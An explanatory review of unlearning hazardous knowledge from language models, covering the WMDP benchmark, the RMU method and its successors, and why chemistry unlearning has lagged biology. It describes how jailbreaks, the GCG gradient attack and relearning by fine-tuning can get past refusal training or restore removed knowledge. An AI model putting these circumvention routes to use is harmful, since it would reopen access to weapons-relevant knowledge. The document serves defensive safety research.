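# Why chemistry unlearning in language models has lagged behind biology unlearning

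## How hazardous knowledge is unlearned and how the result is tested

Machine unlearning is further training of a finished model, meant to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from huge collections of text, a small part of which would help someone build a weapon. Since 2024, researchers have worked on removing such knowledge, mostly in biology and cybersecurity and only a little in chemistry.

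Unlearning began as a privacy tool. If a customer demands that a company delete her records, the company needs to erase their influence from a model it has already trained, and it knows exactly which records to target. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied unlearning to something less clearly defined, a whole domain of hazardous knowledge, which the developer can only sample. This sample, called the forget set, is text that represents the knowledge to be removed. Developers use a second body of text, the retain set, during unlearning to preserve the model's other knowledge.

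### Unlearning, refusal and filtering

Most chatbots decline dangerous requests because their developers trained them to. Refusal training changes a model's answers but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. A model trained to refuse requests for bread recipes still contains the recipes, and a cleverly written prompt (a "jailbreak") can extract them. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, a plain-language announcement of the same work, argues for unlearning on the grounds that a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model no longer has.

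Developers can also filter hazardous text out of the training data. Li and colleagues see this approach as limited because few people besides the original developer can influence the training data, and because a user who can fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples) may restore the missing knowledge. A company can apply unlearning later, after any fine-tuning and right before it serves the model to the public.

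That argument only covers models that stay on a company's own servers. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them, and the knowledge can come back, which researchers call relearning. Li and colleagues saw this with the first release of their benchmark and method, when fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored the model's score on the cybersecurity questions. They also expected unlearning to make the model somewhat less useful to legitimate users, and suggested that companies serve the unlearned model to everyone and keep the full one for vetted professionals.

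### The WMDP questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark consists of 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biology (WMDP-Bio), 1,987 on cybersecurity (WMDP-Cyber) and 408 on chemistry (WMDP-Chem). The first release had 4,157 questions, so its scores are not directly comparable with later ones. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

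The writers began with threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to get through, and wrote questions for those stages. The biology categories include dual-use virology (228 questions), research on enhanced pandemic pathogens (233) and viral vectors (228). In cybersecurity, 1,242 of the 1,987 questions cover finding vulnerabilities and turning them into working attacks. The largest chemistry category is general knowledge, with 127 questions, followed by synthesis with 78 and deployment with 65. The other 138 cover sourcing, purification, analysis, evasion of detection and miscellaneous topics.

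The chemistry part has only 408 questions, so its scores are less precise than those of the other two parts. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 1.8 points on the biology questions and 4.2 points on the chemistry questions. A three-point change in a chemistry score may therefore be noise.

The answer key to a public test of weapons knowledge would be useful to people who want to misuse it. Li and colleagues therefore wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, which is why the name includes "proxy". They reasoned that a model which loses this knowledge will lose the dangerous part too. Experts flagged questions that came too close, and the team dropped them. Two further experts then checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive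 content, and lawyers assessed the whole set against US export controls.

For biology, there is some evidence that unlearning the proxy also removes the hazardous knowledge it stands in for. The team checked this only in biology, using 122 questions it had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open chatbot, scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

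To score a model, a program presents the question with its options and takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D gets the highest probability. Guessing gives 25%, the chance level, and that is the target. Going lower is no improvement, since a model with no knowledge of the subject should still be right a quarter of the time. And because models start from different heights in different domains, the raw drop in points can mislead. A fairer measure is the share of above-chance accuracy removed:

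$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - 25}$$

Falls in accuracy from 65% to 35% and from 45% to 30% both remove three quarters of the margin above the 25% expected from guessing, though the second fall is only half as many points.

The practical floor for WMDP scores may be somewhat above 25%. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) suggests that some WMDP questions may be easy to guess without knowing the answer, in which case even a perfectly unlearned model would score a few points higher than 25%. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

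Any procedure that wrecks the model will also produce a low score, so every unlearning experiment needs a second test to check for the loss of harmless knowledge. The usual choice is MMLU, which *ICCU* (2026) describes as roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Li and colleagues added MT-Bench, a test of conversation that GPT-4 grades.

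MMLU is a coarse check for this purpose because most of its subjects have nothing to do with pathogens or exploits. A model could lose much of its legitimate microbiology knowledge with little change in its average score. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) raises this problem and provides a set of "boundary" questions to address it, which cover expert-level but legitimate science closely related to the WMDP material.

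### RMU, step by step

RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, is the method Li and colleagues introduced along with the benchmark. What follows is the procedure in version 7 of their paper. (The first version described a predecessor called CUT, with different results.)

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a vector or long list of numbers that encodes what the layers so far have computed about it. RMU corrupts these vectors on hazardous text and is designed to leave them unchanged on all other text.

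The procedure needs two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference, and training changes the other. The experimenter picks a layer $\ell$ and draws a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1, sampling its entries uniformly between 0 and 1. The same $\mathbf{u}$ stays in use throughout the training. Then comes the forget loss, the quantity that training tries to make small on hazardous text:

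$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\cdot\mathbf{u}\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $D_{\text{forget}}$ is the forget set, $x_f$ is one passage from it, $L_f$ is the number of tokens in the passage and $t$ is a single token. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is that token's activation at layer $\ell$ in the copy being trained. The number $c$ sets the length of the target vector, the double bars with the exponent give a squared distance, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over passages. The loss is the average squared distance between the activations on hazardous text and one fixed, meaningless point, $c\cdot\mathbf{u}$, so reducing it moves the activation of every token in the forget set towards that point.

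Left to itself, this would soon ruin the whole model. The retain loss pushes the other way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The symbols match those above, except that $D_{\text{retain}}$ is the retain set, $x_r$ is a passage of harmless text and $L_r$ is its length. $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is the activation of the same token in the untouched copy. The two copies start out identical, so this loss starts at zero. It grows as the damage spreads to harmless text, and training then pushes it back down.

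The full loss adds the two, with a weight $\alpha$ on the second:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The settings vary a lot between models. The team used $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$ for Zephyr-7B, $c = 300$ and $\alpha = 350$ for the larger Yi-34B, and $c = 300$ and $\alpha = 1600$ for Mixtral-8x7B. They found the layer, the weight and the number of training steps (150 to 500) by trial and error, so other groups that re-run the method on a new model need to search again.

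The team computed the loss at layer $\ell$ and updated only a small part of the network: the MLP blocks in that layer and the two before it. They assumed that the model encodes knowledge in MLP blocks. They used layer 7 in Zephyr-7B and Mixtral and layer 15 in Yi-34B, all fairly early. To unlearn two domains, they alternated between one update on biology text and one on cybersecurity text. The forget sets came from research papers and GitHub pages and did not include the WMDP questions, so a drop in the score has to come from generalisation.

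The team chose Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set because RMU did better when the retain text was plainly unlike the forget text. When the two were similar, the retain loss tended to restore the unwanted knowledge. The team had also built retain sets from general biology papers and ordinary programming material, which ought to define much more precisely what the model should keep. Training with Wikitext doesn't show where hazardous biology ends and ordinary biology begins, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU can't learn that boundary from it.

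According to the 2024 paper, pushing activations towards a random point makes a model fail at questions because the later layers have difficulty processing the oversized vectors. CUT had steered the activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's, but when the team took CUT apart they found that only the size of the vectors mattered, so they switched to a random vector. In 2025, *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, by Dang, Pham and colleagues, added a mathematical analysis. If every hazardous token lands near $c\cdot\mathbf{u}$, the later layers receive nearly the same input whatever the question was, and the scores they assign to possible next words become close to random. Measurements on Zephyr-7B fit this analysis, as the model's top-scoring word had a lower score after RMU than before, which shows up as wrong or nonsensical answers.

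### The 2024 results

Li and colleagues used RMU to make three open chat models unlearn hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, but not chemistry. The table shows scores before and after unlearning, as percentages except for MT-Bench, which has its own scale.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
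| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Biology accuracy fell about twice as many points as cybersecurity accuracy, mostly because it started higher. Unlearning removed 84%, 89% and 82% of the above-chance accuracy in biology, and 83%, 84% and 79% in cybersecurity. MMLU accuracy fell by one or two points overall, but fell sharply in virology and computer security.

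Three older methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr-7B, which helps explain why RMU became the standard comparison. SCRUB, which came from image classification, reduced the biology score only to 43.8 and lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.33 to 1.43, leaving the model barely able to hold a conversation. LLMU left the biology score at 59.5 and lowered the MMLU score by more than 13 points.

It is less certain that the knowledge was removed. In one test the team trained simple classifiers to read the right answer off the unlearned model's activations. These did only slightly better than chance at every layer, which suggests the activations did not hold the answers in plain form. A second test used GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of gibberish to add to a prompt. It succeeded in under 50 steps on the original Yi-34B and had not succeeded after 2,500 on the unlearned model,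 but the test covered only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. Dang and colleagues explain the failure by noting that GCG follows gradients, which are close to zero when all hazardous inputs produce nearly the same activation, so they can't guide the search. GCG could therefore fail even if the model still had the knowledge. Li and colleagues wrote that, since only three layers change, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

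### What later work changed

The first well-known repair to RMU changes how the number $c$ is set. Dang and colleagues tried RMU with $c$ fixed at 6.5 at every layer of Zephyr-7B from the third to the last, and found that it worked in layers 3 to 10 but failed from layer 11 on. Activations get longer deeper in the network, and where they are already longer than $c$, the forget loss never converges and the activations stay as they were. Adaptive RMU replaces $c$ with $\beta\lVert h_{\text{frozen}}(x_f)\rVert$, the length of the passage's own activation in the frozen model times a constant $\beta$, so that the target is always long enough for the layer. Someone still has to choose $\beta$; Dang and colleagues tried four values and reported results for 5. At layer 7, Adaptive RMU brought Zephyr-7B to 23.7 on WMDP-Bio and 26.5 on WMDP-Cyber, with MMLU at 55.0. Their own run of ordinary RMU gave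 28.8, 28.8 and 56.8. Adaptive RMU therefore reduces biology accuracy to chance, but lowers MMLU by 1.8 points more than ordinary RMU does.

Other work changes the target itself. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) includes a variant, RSV, that adds a random vector to each activation's original value, so the activations for hazardous passages are no longer all pushed toward one point. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) proposes a milder goal, in which activations may still differ from one another as long as they carry no information about the next token. In its analysis, RMU's collapse to a single point is the most extreme way to achieve this. The target's direction can also be chosen freely, and the choice can be useful. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces the random target vector with one that represents truthfulness, and the unlearned models then do better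 on a test of truthful answers.

A third group of papers tries to make unlearning more precise and harder to reverse by relearning. Most argue that RMU disturbs features shared by hazardous and harmless text. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for perturbing all features alike and instead selects which ones to perturb. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) directs the forget loss at the minor components of the activations, the directions in which they vary least, because fine-tuning easily reverses changes along the main directions. The CIR paper removes the common part of the representations before unlearning and claims the largest gains, with over 30 times the robustness of earlier methods and 30 times less disruption.

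The best-balanced recent result on the plain biology score may be from *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026). Its method, NSRU, trains the model towards safe replacement answers. WMDP-Bio fell from 63.6 to 27.3, which removed 94% of the above-chance accuracy, while MMLU fell from 57.7 to 56.5 and the MMLU subjects nearest to biology lost only one point. *RA$^2$* (2026), which is meant to protect knowledge close to the forget set, reports a WMDP-Bio score of 29.3 for Zephyr-7B. That is lower than the 2024 figure for RMU but higher than the 27.3 the paper itself reports for RMU.

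RMU's performance depends a great deal on who runs it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* that a method called UUE beats RMU, but they compare it against a weak RMU baseline.

| Source | Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | RMU | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Dang and colleagues | RMU | 63.7 → 28.8 | 58.1 → 56.8 |
| Dang and colleagues | Adaptive RMU | 63.7 → 23.7 | 58.1 → 55.0 |
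| Wang and colleagues | RMU | 64.5 → 40.9 | 60.8 → 42.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | UUE | 64.5 → 37.0 | 60.8 → 48.7 |
| *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* | RMU | 63.6 → 24.7 | 57.7 → 23.0 |
| *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* | NSRU | 63.6 → 27.3 | 57.7 → 56.5 |

UUE leaves more biology knowledge in place than the original RMU did, and its MMLU score is also lower. Wang and colleagues emphasize MMLU subjects close to the hazardous ones, so the MMLU scores may not be strictly comparable. In their results for Yi-34B, RMU's cybersecurity and MMLU scores are identical to those Li and colleagues reported in 2024, but its biology score is 51.2 instead of 30.7. In the NSRU comparison, RMU reduced the model's MMLU score to below chance. Poor tuning seems the most likely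 reason for most of this variation, given how much $c$ and $\alpha$ had to vary between models in 2024. A claim to outperform RMU therefore means little unless the reader also checks the RMU score reported with it.

Some results aren't comparable at all. *GROM* (2026) uses the WMDP-Bio questions themselves as its forget set, so its score measures how well a model forgets those questions, not whether unlearning from related text carries over to them.

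Unlearning is still usually tested on Zephyr-7B, a small model from 2023. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) describes it as the benchmark's standard model and combines the biology and cybersecurity scores into one number. Zephyr-7B starts at about 64% on WMDP-Bio, whereas Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b both score above 86%. Success on the small model doesn't seem to transfer automatically to larger ones. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) examined twelve unlearned versions of Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, and eleven of them scored as high on WMDP as the original or slightly higher. Only Adaptive RMU lowered the biology score, from 81.5 to 74.5, a loss of about 12% of the above-chance accuracy. Adaptive RMU scales its target to the model's own activations, so a badly chosen $c$ may partly explain why ordinary RMU failed there.

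## What has been reported for chemistry

The claim that chemistry unlearning has lagged can mean that researchers have tried it less often or that it works less well. Counting papers is enough to test the first claim. Testing the second requires an experiment that uses one method to unlearn both biology and chemistry in the same model, and few groups have published one.

### Measured but not unlearned

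Li and colleagues deliberately left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments. They considered the chemistry questions useful for measuring hazard, but doubted that unlearning chemistry was worth the harm to a model's general abilities. They reported no failed chemistry experiments, so the omission doesn't show how well RMU would have worked.

Because of this decision, Li and colleagues published forget and retain text for biology and cybersecurity but none for chemistry. They also set up three practice tasks, in which a method has to unlearn one academic subject from MMLU (economics, law or physics) and keep the others. A researcher using these materials could start on biology at once but would have had to collect text before working on chemistry.

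The appendix does give chemistry scores for the models that had unlearned the other two domains:

| Model | Method | WMDP-Chem | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | LLMU | 45.8 → 41.4 | 58.1 → 44.7 |
| Zephyr-7B | SCRUB | 45.8 → 40.4 | 58.1 → 51.2 |
| Zephyr-7B | SSD | 45.8 → 33.8 | 58.1 → 40.7 |
| Yi-34B | RMU | 58.6 → 55.4 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | RMU | 55.2 → 54.7 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

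RMU barely reduced accuracy on chemistry questions. It removed none of the above-chance accuracy in Zephyr-7B, about 10% in Yi-34B and 2% in Mixtral. In the same Zephyr-7B model, accuracy on the MMLU virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is chance level. RMU therefore impaired harmless knowledge close to the forget text, but hazardous chemistry knowledge has to be unlearned directly.

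SSD, which weakens the parameters that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, lowered the chemistry score by 12 points without using any chemistry text. It also lowered the MMLU score by 17 points, so general damage to the model probably caused the chemistry drop.

### The direct comparison on Llama-3-8B

The main direct comparison comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Several of them had also worked on WMDP. They wanted a safeguard that survives fine-tuning, and most of the relevant results are baselines for their own method, TAR. They applied each method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, separately for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For chemistry, they used their own private forget set.

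They compared RMU with four other methods:

- **LLMU** trains the model to predict the forget text badly, with ordinary training on the retain text alongside.
- **Max Entropy** trains the model to spread its prediction of the next token evenly over the whole vocabulary whenever it reads forget text.
- **Min Posterior** lowers the probability the model gives to the token that really comes next in the forget text, and stops once that probability is as low as an even spread would make it.
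- **TAR** first pushes the activations for each hazardous token towards a random vector assigned to that token. It then simulates fine-tuning attacks over and over, and adjusts the weights so that the model remains unsure about hazardous text even after an attack.

The table gives percent accuracy after unlearning. "Kept" is accuracy on MMLU excluding subjects related to the unlearned domain, so the chemistry figure does not measure damage to ordinary chemistry knowledge.

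| Method | WMDP-Bio | Kept | WMDP-Chem | Kept | WMDP-Cyber | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 67.3 | 47.8 | 68.2 | 46.4 | 68.2 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 65.8 | 27.5 | 67.6 | 29.5 | 66.8 |
| LLMU | 29.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 67.0 | 27.6 | 66.1 |
| Max Entropy | 33.2 | 65.0 | 50.0 | 67.5 | 28.7 | 66.5 |
| Min Posterior | 50.4 | 65.6 | 49.5 | 66.8 | 41.8 | 66.6 |
| TAR | 28.1 | 54.7 | 28.4 | 56.5 | 23.6 | 60.7 |

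In raw points RMU seems to do about half as well on chemistry as on biology, with a drop of 20.3 points against 39.3. But Llama-3-8B knew much less of the chemistry to begin with. Its chemistry score was only 22.8 points above chance, so no method could have removed 39 points without going far below guessing. The share of above-chance accuracy removed allows for this:

$$\text{chemistry: } \frac{47.8 - 27.5}{47.8 - 25} = \frac{20.3}{22.8} \approx 89\% \qquad \text{biology: } \frac{70.5 - 31.2}{70.5 - 25} = \frac{39.3}{45.5} \approx 86\%$$

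By this measure RMU worked as well on chemistry as on biology. Its cost on the remaining MMLU subjects was also small, at 0.6 points for chemistry and 1.5 for biology. The same calculation for the other methods gives a less even picture:

| Method | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 86% | 89% | 79% |
| LLMU | 89% | 78% | 88% |
| TAR | 93% | 85% | 107% |
| Max Entropy | 82% | −10% | 83% |
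| Min Posterior | 44% | −7% | 21% |

(A share above 100% means that the score ended below chance, and a negative share means that it rose.)

RMU is the only one of the five methods that removed a larger share in chemistry than in biology. For LLMU and TAR, the shortfall in chemistry is two or three questions in every hundred, which is within the sampling error of a 408-question test. These two results are at most weak evidence that chemistry is slightly harder. Neither method in the last two rows lowered the chemistry score at all.

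Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted two older methods to language models, but the results add little evidence. The first, MLAC-AR, lowered the chemistry score to 29.9 and the biology score to 31.2, but accuracy on the kept subjects fell below 50% in both cases. The second, SOPHON-AR, did not produce a usable model in any domain.

### Why two methods failed on chemistry

The paper does not explain why Max Entropy and Min Posterior failed on chemistry. Its appendices do describe how the team trained each method, in enough detail to rule out some simple explanations.

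Min Posterior was weak in all three domains. It removed less than half of the margin in biology and about a fifth in cybersecurity, so its failure on chemistry may have little to do with chemistry. Max Entropy is more interesting because it did well in biology and cybersecurity.

A low starting score can't explain Max Entropy's poor result on chemistry. Llama-3-8B started at 46.4 on cybersecurity, slightly below its chemistry score, and Max Entropy still lowered it to 28.7. The private chemistry text can't have been useless either, because RMU and LLMU both succeeded after training on it. Methods also don't need to disturb activations, as RMU and the first stage of TAR do, to work on chemistry. LLMU works on the model's predictions, as Max Entropy does, and it lowered the chemistry score to 30.1.

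Tuning is a better candidate. For LLMU, Max Entropy and Min Posterior, the team searched over four learning rates, two training lengths and two warm-up settings. They reported a single best combination, apparently for all three methods and all three domains. Its learning rate was the highest of the four, so a higher one might have done better. RMU was not part of this search, and its setting $c$, which controls how far it pushes the activations, was 20 for biology, 30 for cybersecurity and 50 for chemistry.

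The larger $c$ might mean that chemistry knowledge is harder to remove. This is weak evidence, because in 2024 $c$ had varied far more than that between models on the same biology text. The settings do show that RMU got an adjustment for chemistry that Max Entropy seems not to have had.

The retain text also differed. RMU used Wikitext, as in the 2024 paper, while the other three baselines used general biology text in every domain, including chemistry. Such text may contain a fair amount of ordinary chemistry, and training on it could have worked against the unlearning. This is a guess, and it has the same weakness as the tuning explanation, because LLMU succeeded with the same retain text and the same search.

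Max Entropy has been tested on chemistry only once, and a method that fails in one set of experiments can do well in another. LLMU was one of the methods that did much worse than RMU on Zephyr-7B in 2024, but when Tamirisa and colleagues ran a modified version on Llama-3-8B, it did about as well as RMU. Max Entropy's result is evidence that some methods that work on biology can fail on chemistry, but it doesn't show that unlearning in general does.

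### What further fine-tuning restored

Chemistry might also lag because the removed knowledge comes back more easily, which the first score would not measure. Tamirisa and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the unlearned models in 24 different ways for chemistry and cybersecurity and 26 for biology, then averaging the resulting scores.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Chem | WMDP-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
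| RMU | 31.2 → 64.9 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 29.5 → 42.2 |
| LLMU | 29.9 → 61.3 | 30.1 → 44.3 | 27.6 → 41.3 |
| TAR | 28.1 → 35.2 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 23.6 → 28.6 |

After RMU, fine-tuning restored about 91% of the points lost on the chemistry test and 86% of those lost on the biology test. The chemistry test is too small for this difference to be meaningful. RMU's good initial score on chemistry, like its score on biology, therefore holds only as long as nobody else can train the model.

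TAR held up much better. It did best in chemistry, where the attacks recovered no knowledge on average. However, the chemistry test was somewhat easier, because in biology the team also attacked with hazardous text that was not used in TAR's training, and they had no equally good second collection for chemistry. Harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back either. When the team trained the chemistry version of TAR on economics texts, the model's accuracy on economics questions rose from 58.6 to 62.8, while its WMDP-Chem score went from 28.4 to 27.5.

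This protection lowered accuracy on the kept subjects by nearly 12 points for chemistry, while RMU lowered it by less than one point. Tamirisa and colleagues corrected their first release because some of the text they had used to preserve the model's general abilities contained forget-set material, and a fault in the data loading had made the test attacks too similar to the training attacks. The figures above are from the corrected version. In that version, TAR consistently resists attacks of the usual length, but its resistance to attacks twice as long varies with the order of the training data.

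### Chemistry results since 2024

*ICCU* has the most detailed later results. Its own method doesn't change the model's weights but adds refusal rules outside the model, so it isn't unlearning in the sense used here. But the paper compares it with five methods that do change the weights, and gives a chemistry score for each. The experimenters applied unlearning to biology, then cybersecurity, then chemistry, and tested the model after all three rounds.

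Besides RMU, the five include gradient ascent (GA), which trains the model to predict the forget text badly, and NPO, which treats forget-set answers as examples of what not to say. LUNAR works on the model's internal representations, as RMU does, and O³ was built for successive unlearning requests.

| Model | Method | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Chem | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | 79.6 | 57.9 | 59.1 | 74.7 |
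| Qwen3-14B | GA | 25.5 | 27.8 | 23.7 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | NPO | 26.3 | 27.1 | 24.4 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | RMU | 46.1 | 42.5 | 39.9 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | LUNAR | 44.8 | 41.7 | 38.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | O³ | 25.6 | 26.7 | 23.0 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 69.7 | 42.0 | 51.5 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | GA | 28.8 | 25.5 | 29.9 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | NPO | 27.9 | 26.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMU | 29.3 | 27.7 | 25.5 | 26.4 |
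| Llama-3-8B | LUNAR | 28.1 | 26.9 | 24.8 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | O³ | 25.6 | 26.7 | 23.2 | 49.8 |

More than half of these results have to be set aside because the models failed at every subject, not just chemistry. GA and NPO reduced MMLU accuracy to chance or close to it in both models, and RMU and LUNAR did the same in Llama-3-8B.

The remaining cases are RMU, LUNAR and O³ on Qwen3-14B, and O³ on Llama-3-8B. On Qwen3-14B, RMU removed 61% of the above-chance accuracy in biology, 56% in chemistry and 47% in cybersecurity, while LUNAR removed 64%, 60% and 49%. O³ reduced accuracy to about chance in all three domains on both models. Chemistry doesn't stand out in any of these cases, and RMU and LUNAR were least effective in cybersecurity.

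Two features of the experiment may make chemistry unlearning look more effective than it is. Chemistry came last, so no later round of training could disturb the result. The forget data may also have been the test questions. ICCU derives its rules from the WMDP questions, including all 408 on chemistry, and the set-up suggests that the other methods used the same questions. If so, the task was easier than unlearning from related text.

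The MMLU losses of 13 to 15 points on Qwen3-14B are much larger than those Tamirisa and colleagues saw with RMU. The Qwen3-14B losses can't be attributed to chemistry, because the table shows only the total loss after three rounds.

The two papers also report different scores for the same model before unlearning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets 51.5 on WMDP-Chem in one and 47.8 in the other, so differences of a few points between papers mean little.

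*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) also tested chemistry unlearning. It unlearned biology, chemistry and cybersecurity one after another, in three random orders, using 2,000 WMDP samples for training and 800 for testing. After the third round, its method, MRP, still scored about 0.89, while most of the other methods scored 0.65 or lower. This is a combined score averaged over the different orders, so it doesn't show how chemistry compared with biology. The retain data came from language and social science questions, so the experiment was not set up to protect ordinary chemistry knowledge.

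*SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No, 2025) includes chemistry questions but doesn't test chemistry unlearning. It studies what happens when one prompt contains both a question the model should have forgotten and one it should still answer. Jeung and colleagues wrote a prompt to generate 100 harmless chemistry questions at middle-school level, with matching sets for biology and cybersecurity. The only WMDP model they list is the RMU version of Zephyr-7B released by Li and colleagues, which was trained to forget only biology and cybersecurity. They plot scores by topic but give no chemistry score in the text. Their clearest finding is that biology had the best results when the questions came one at a time and the worst when they came mixed.

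### Which parts of WMDP later papers report

Other papers from 2025 and 2026 use WMDP without chemistry. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) lists only biology and cybersecurity as hazardous domains and doesn't evaluate chemistry. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) describes all three parts of the benchmark but runs experiments only on biology and cybersecurity. *UnlearningSoup* also describes all three parts, but its forgetting score leaves out chemistry.

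| Source | Domains unlearned or scored | Chemistry accuracy after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2024) | Biology, cybersecurity | Yes, but without unlearning chemistry |
| Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) | All three, separately | Yes |
| *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) | All three, in sequence | Only inside a combined score |
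| Jeung and colleagues (2025) | A model that had unlearned biology and cybersecurity | No figure in the text |
| *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) | Biology, cybersecurity | No |
| *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) | Biology, cybersecurity | No |
| *ICCU* (2026) | All three, in sequence | Yes |
| *UnlearningSoup* (2026) | Biology, cybersecurity, as one score | No |

Of the six papers from 2025 and 2026 in the table, only one gives a separate chemistry accuracy for models that had unlearned chemistry. This pattern fits the claim that researchers have tried chemistry less often, but eight papers are a small sample of a large literature, and other WMDP-Chem results may well exist.

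Habit may explain some of the inattention to chemistry. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* describe the benchmark in nearly the same words. Both list the chemistry questions but describe the danger as "bioweapon development or cyberattacks", without mentioning chemical weapons.

The habit matters to anyone who reads these scores as a measure of safety. *UnlearningSoup* combines the biology and cybersecurity accuracies as a root mean square:

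$$\text{Forget Acc} = \sqrt{\frac{(\text{Bio Acc})^2 + (\text{Cyber Acc})^2}{2}}$$

With the 2024 scores for Zephyr-7B, this measure falls from 54.7 to 29.7 after RMU, close to the 25 expected from guessing. The model's accuracy on the chemistry questions stays at 45.8%.

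## The view that hazardous chemistry is scattered through ordinary text

Unlearning requires choosing which documents belong in the forget set, and one explanation for chemistry's lag is that this choice is harder there than in biology. On this view, hazardous biology is mostly found in a recognisable research literature, while hazardous chemistry is scattered in small pieces across many kinds of ordinary text, so any forget set would either miss much of the hazard or include a lot of harmless writing.

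### What a chemistry forget set would have to cover

The threat model behind WMDP-Chem is wide. Li and colleagues divide a chemical attack into five stages: obtaining the materials, making the weapon, purifying and checking the product, transporting it and deploying it. They include explosives as well as toxic agents. An attacker has to stay unnoticed throughout, so the model also takes in knowledge of how the authorities detect such activity. Grouped by subject, fewer than a third of the questions concern laboratory work:

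| Kind of knowledge | Questions | Share of WMDP-Chem |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science of the materials | 127 | 31% |
| Sourcing, deployment and avoiding detection | 121 | 30% |
| Synthesis, purification and analysis | 118 | 29% |
| Miscellaneous | 42 | 10% |

The biology questions are more concentrated. Dual-use virology, enhanced pandemic pathogens and viral vectors make up 54% of them, and all three are research fields whose results appear in journals. Li and colleagues could therefore build the biology forget set from the questions' source papers on PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. No comparable archive covers the sourcing, transport and deployment of chemicals.

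A document's topic is also a weaker sign of hazard in chemistry than in biology. Li and colleagues note that questions within topics such as procurement and synthesis vary widely in hazard. Most people who want to know how to buy or make a chemical have a legitimate reason, and the text that answers them covers the same topics as text that would help an attacker.

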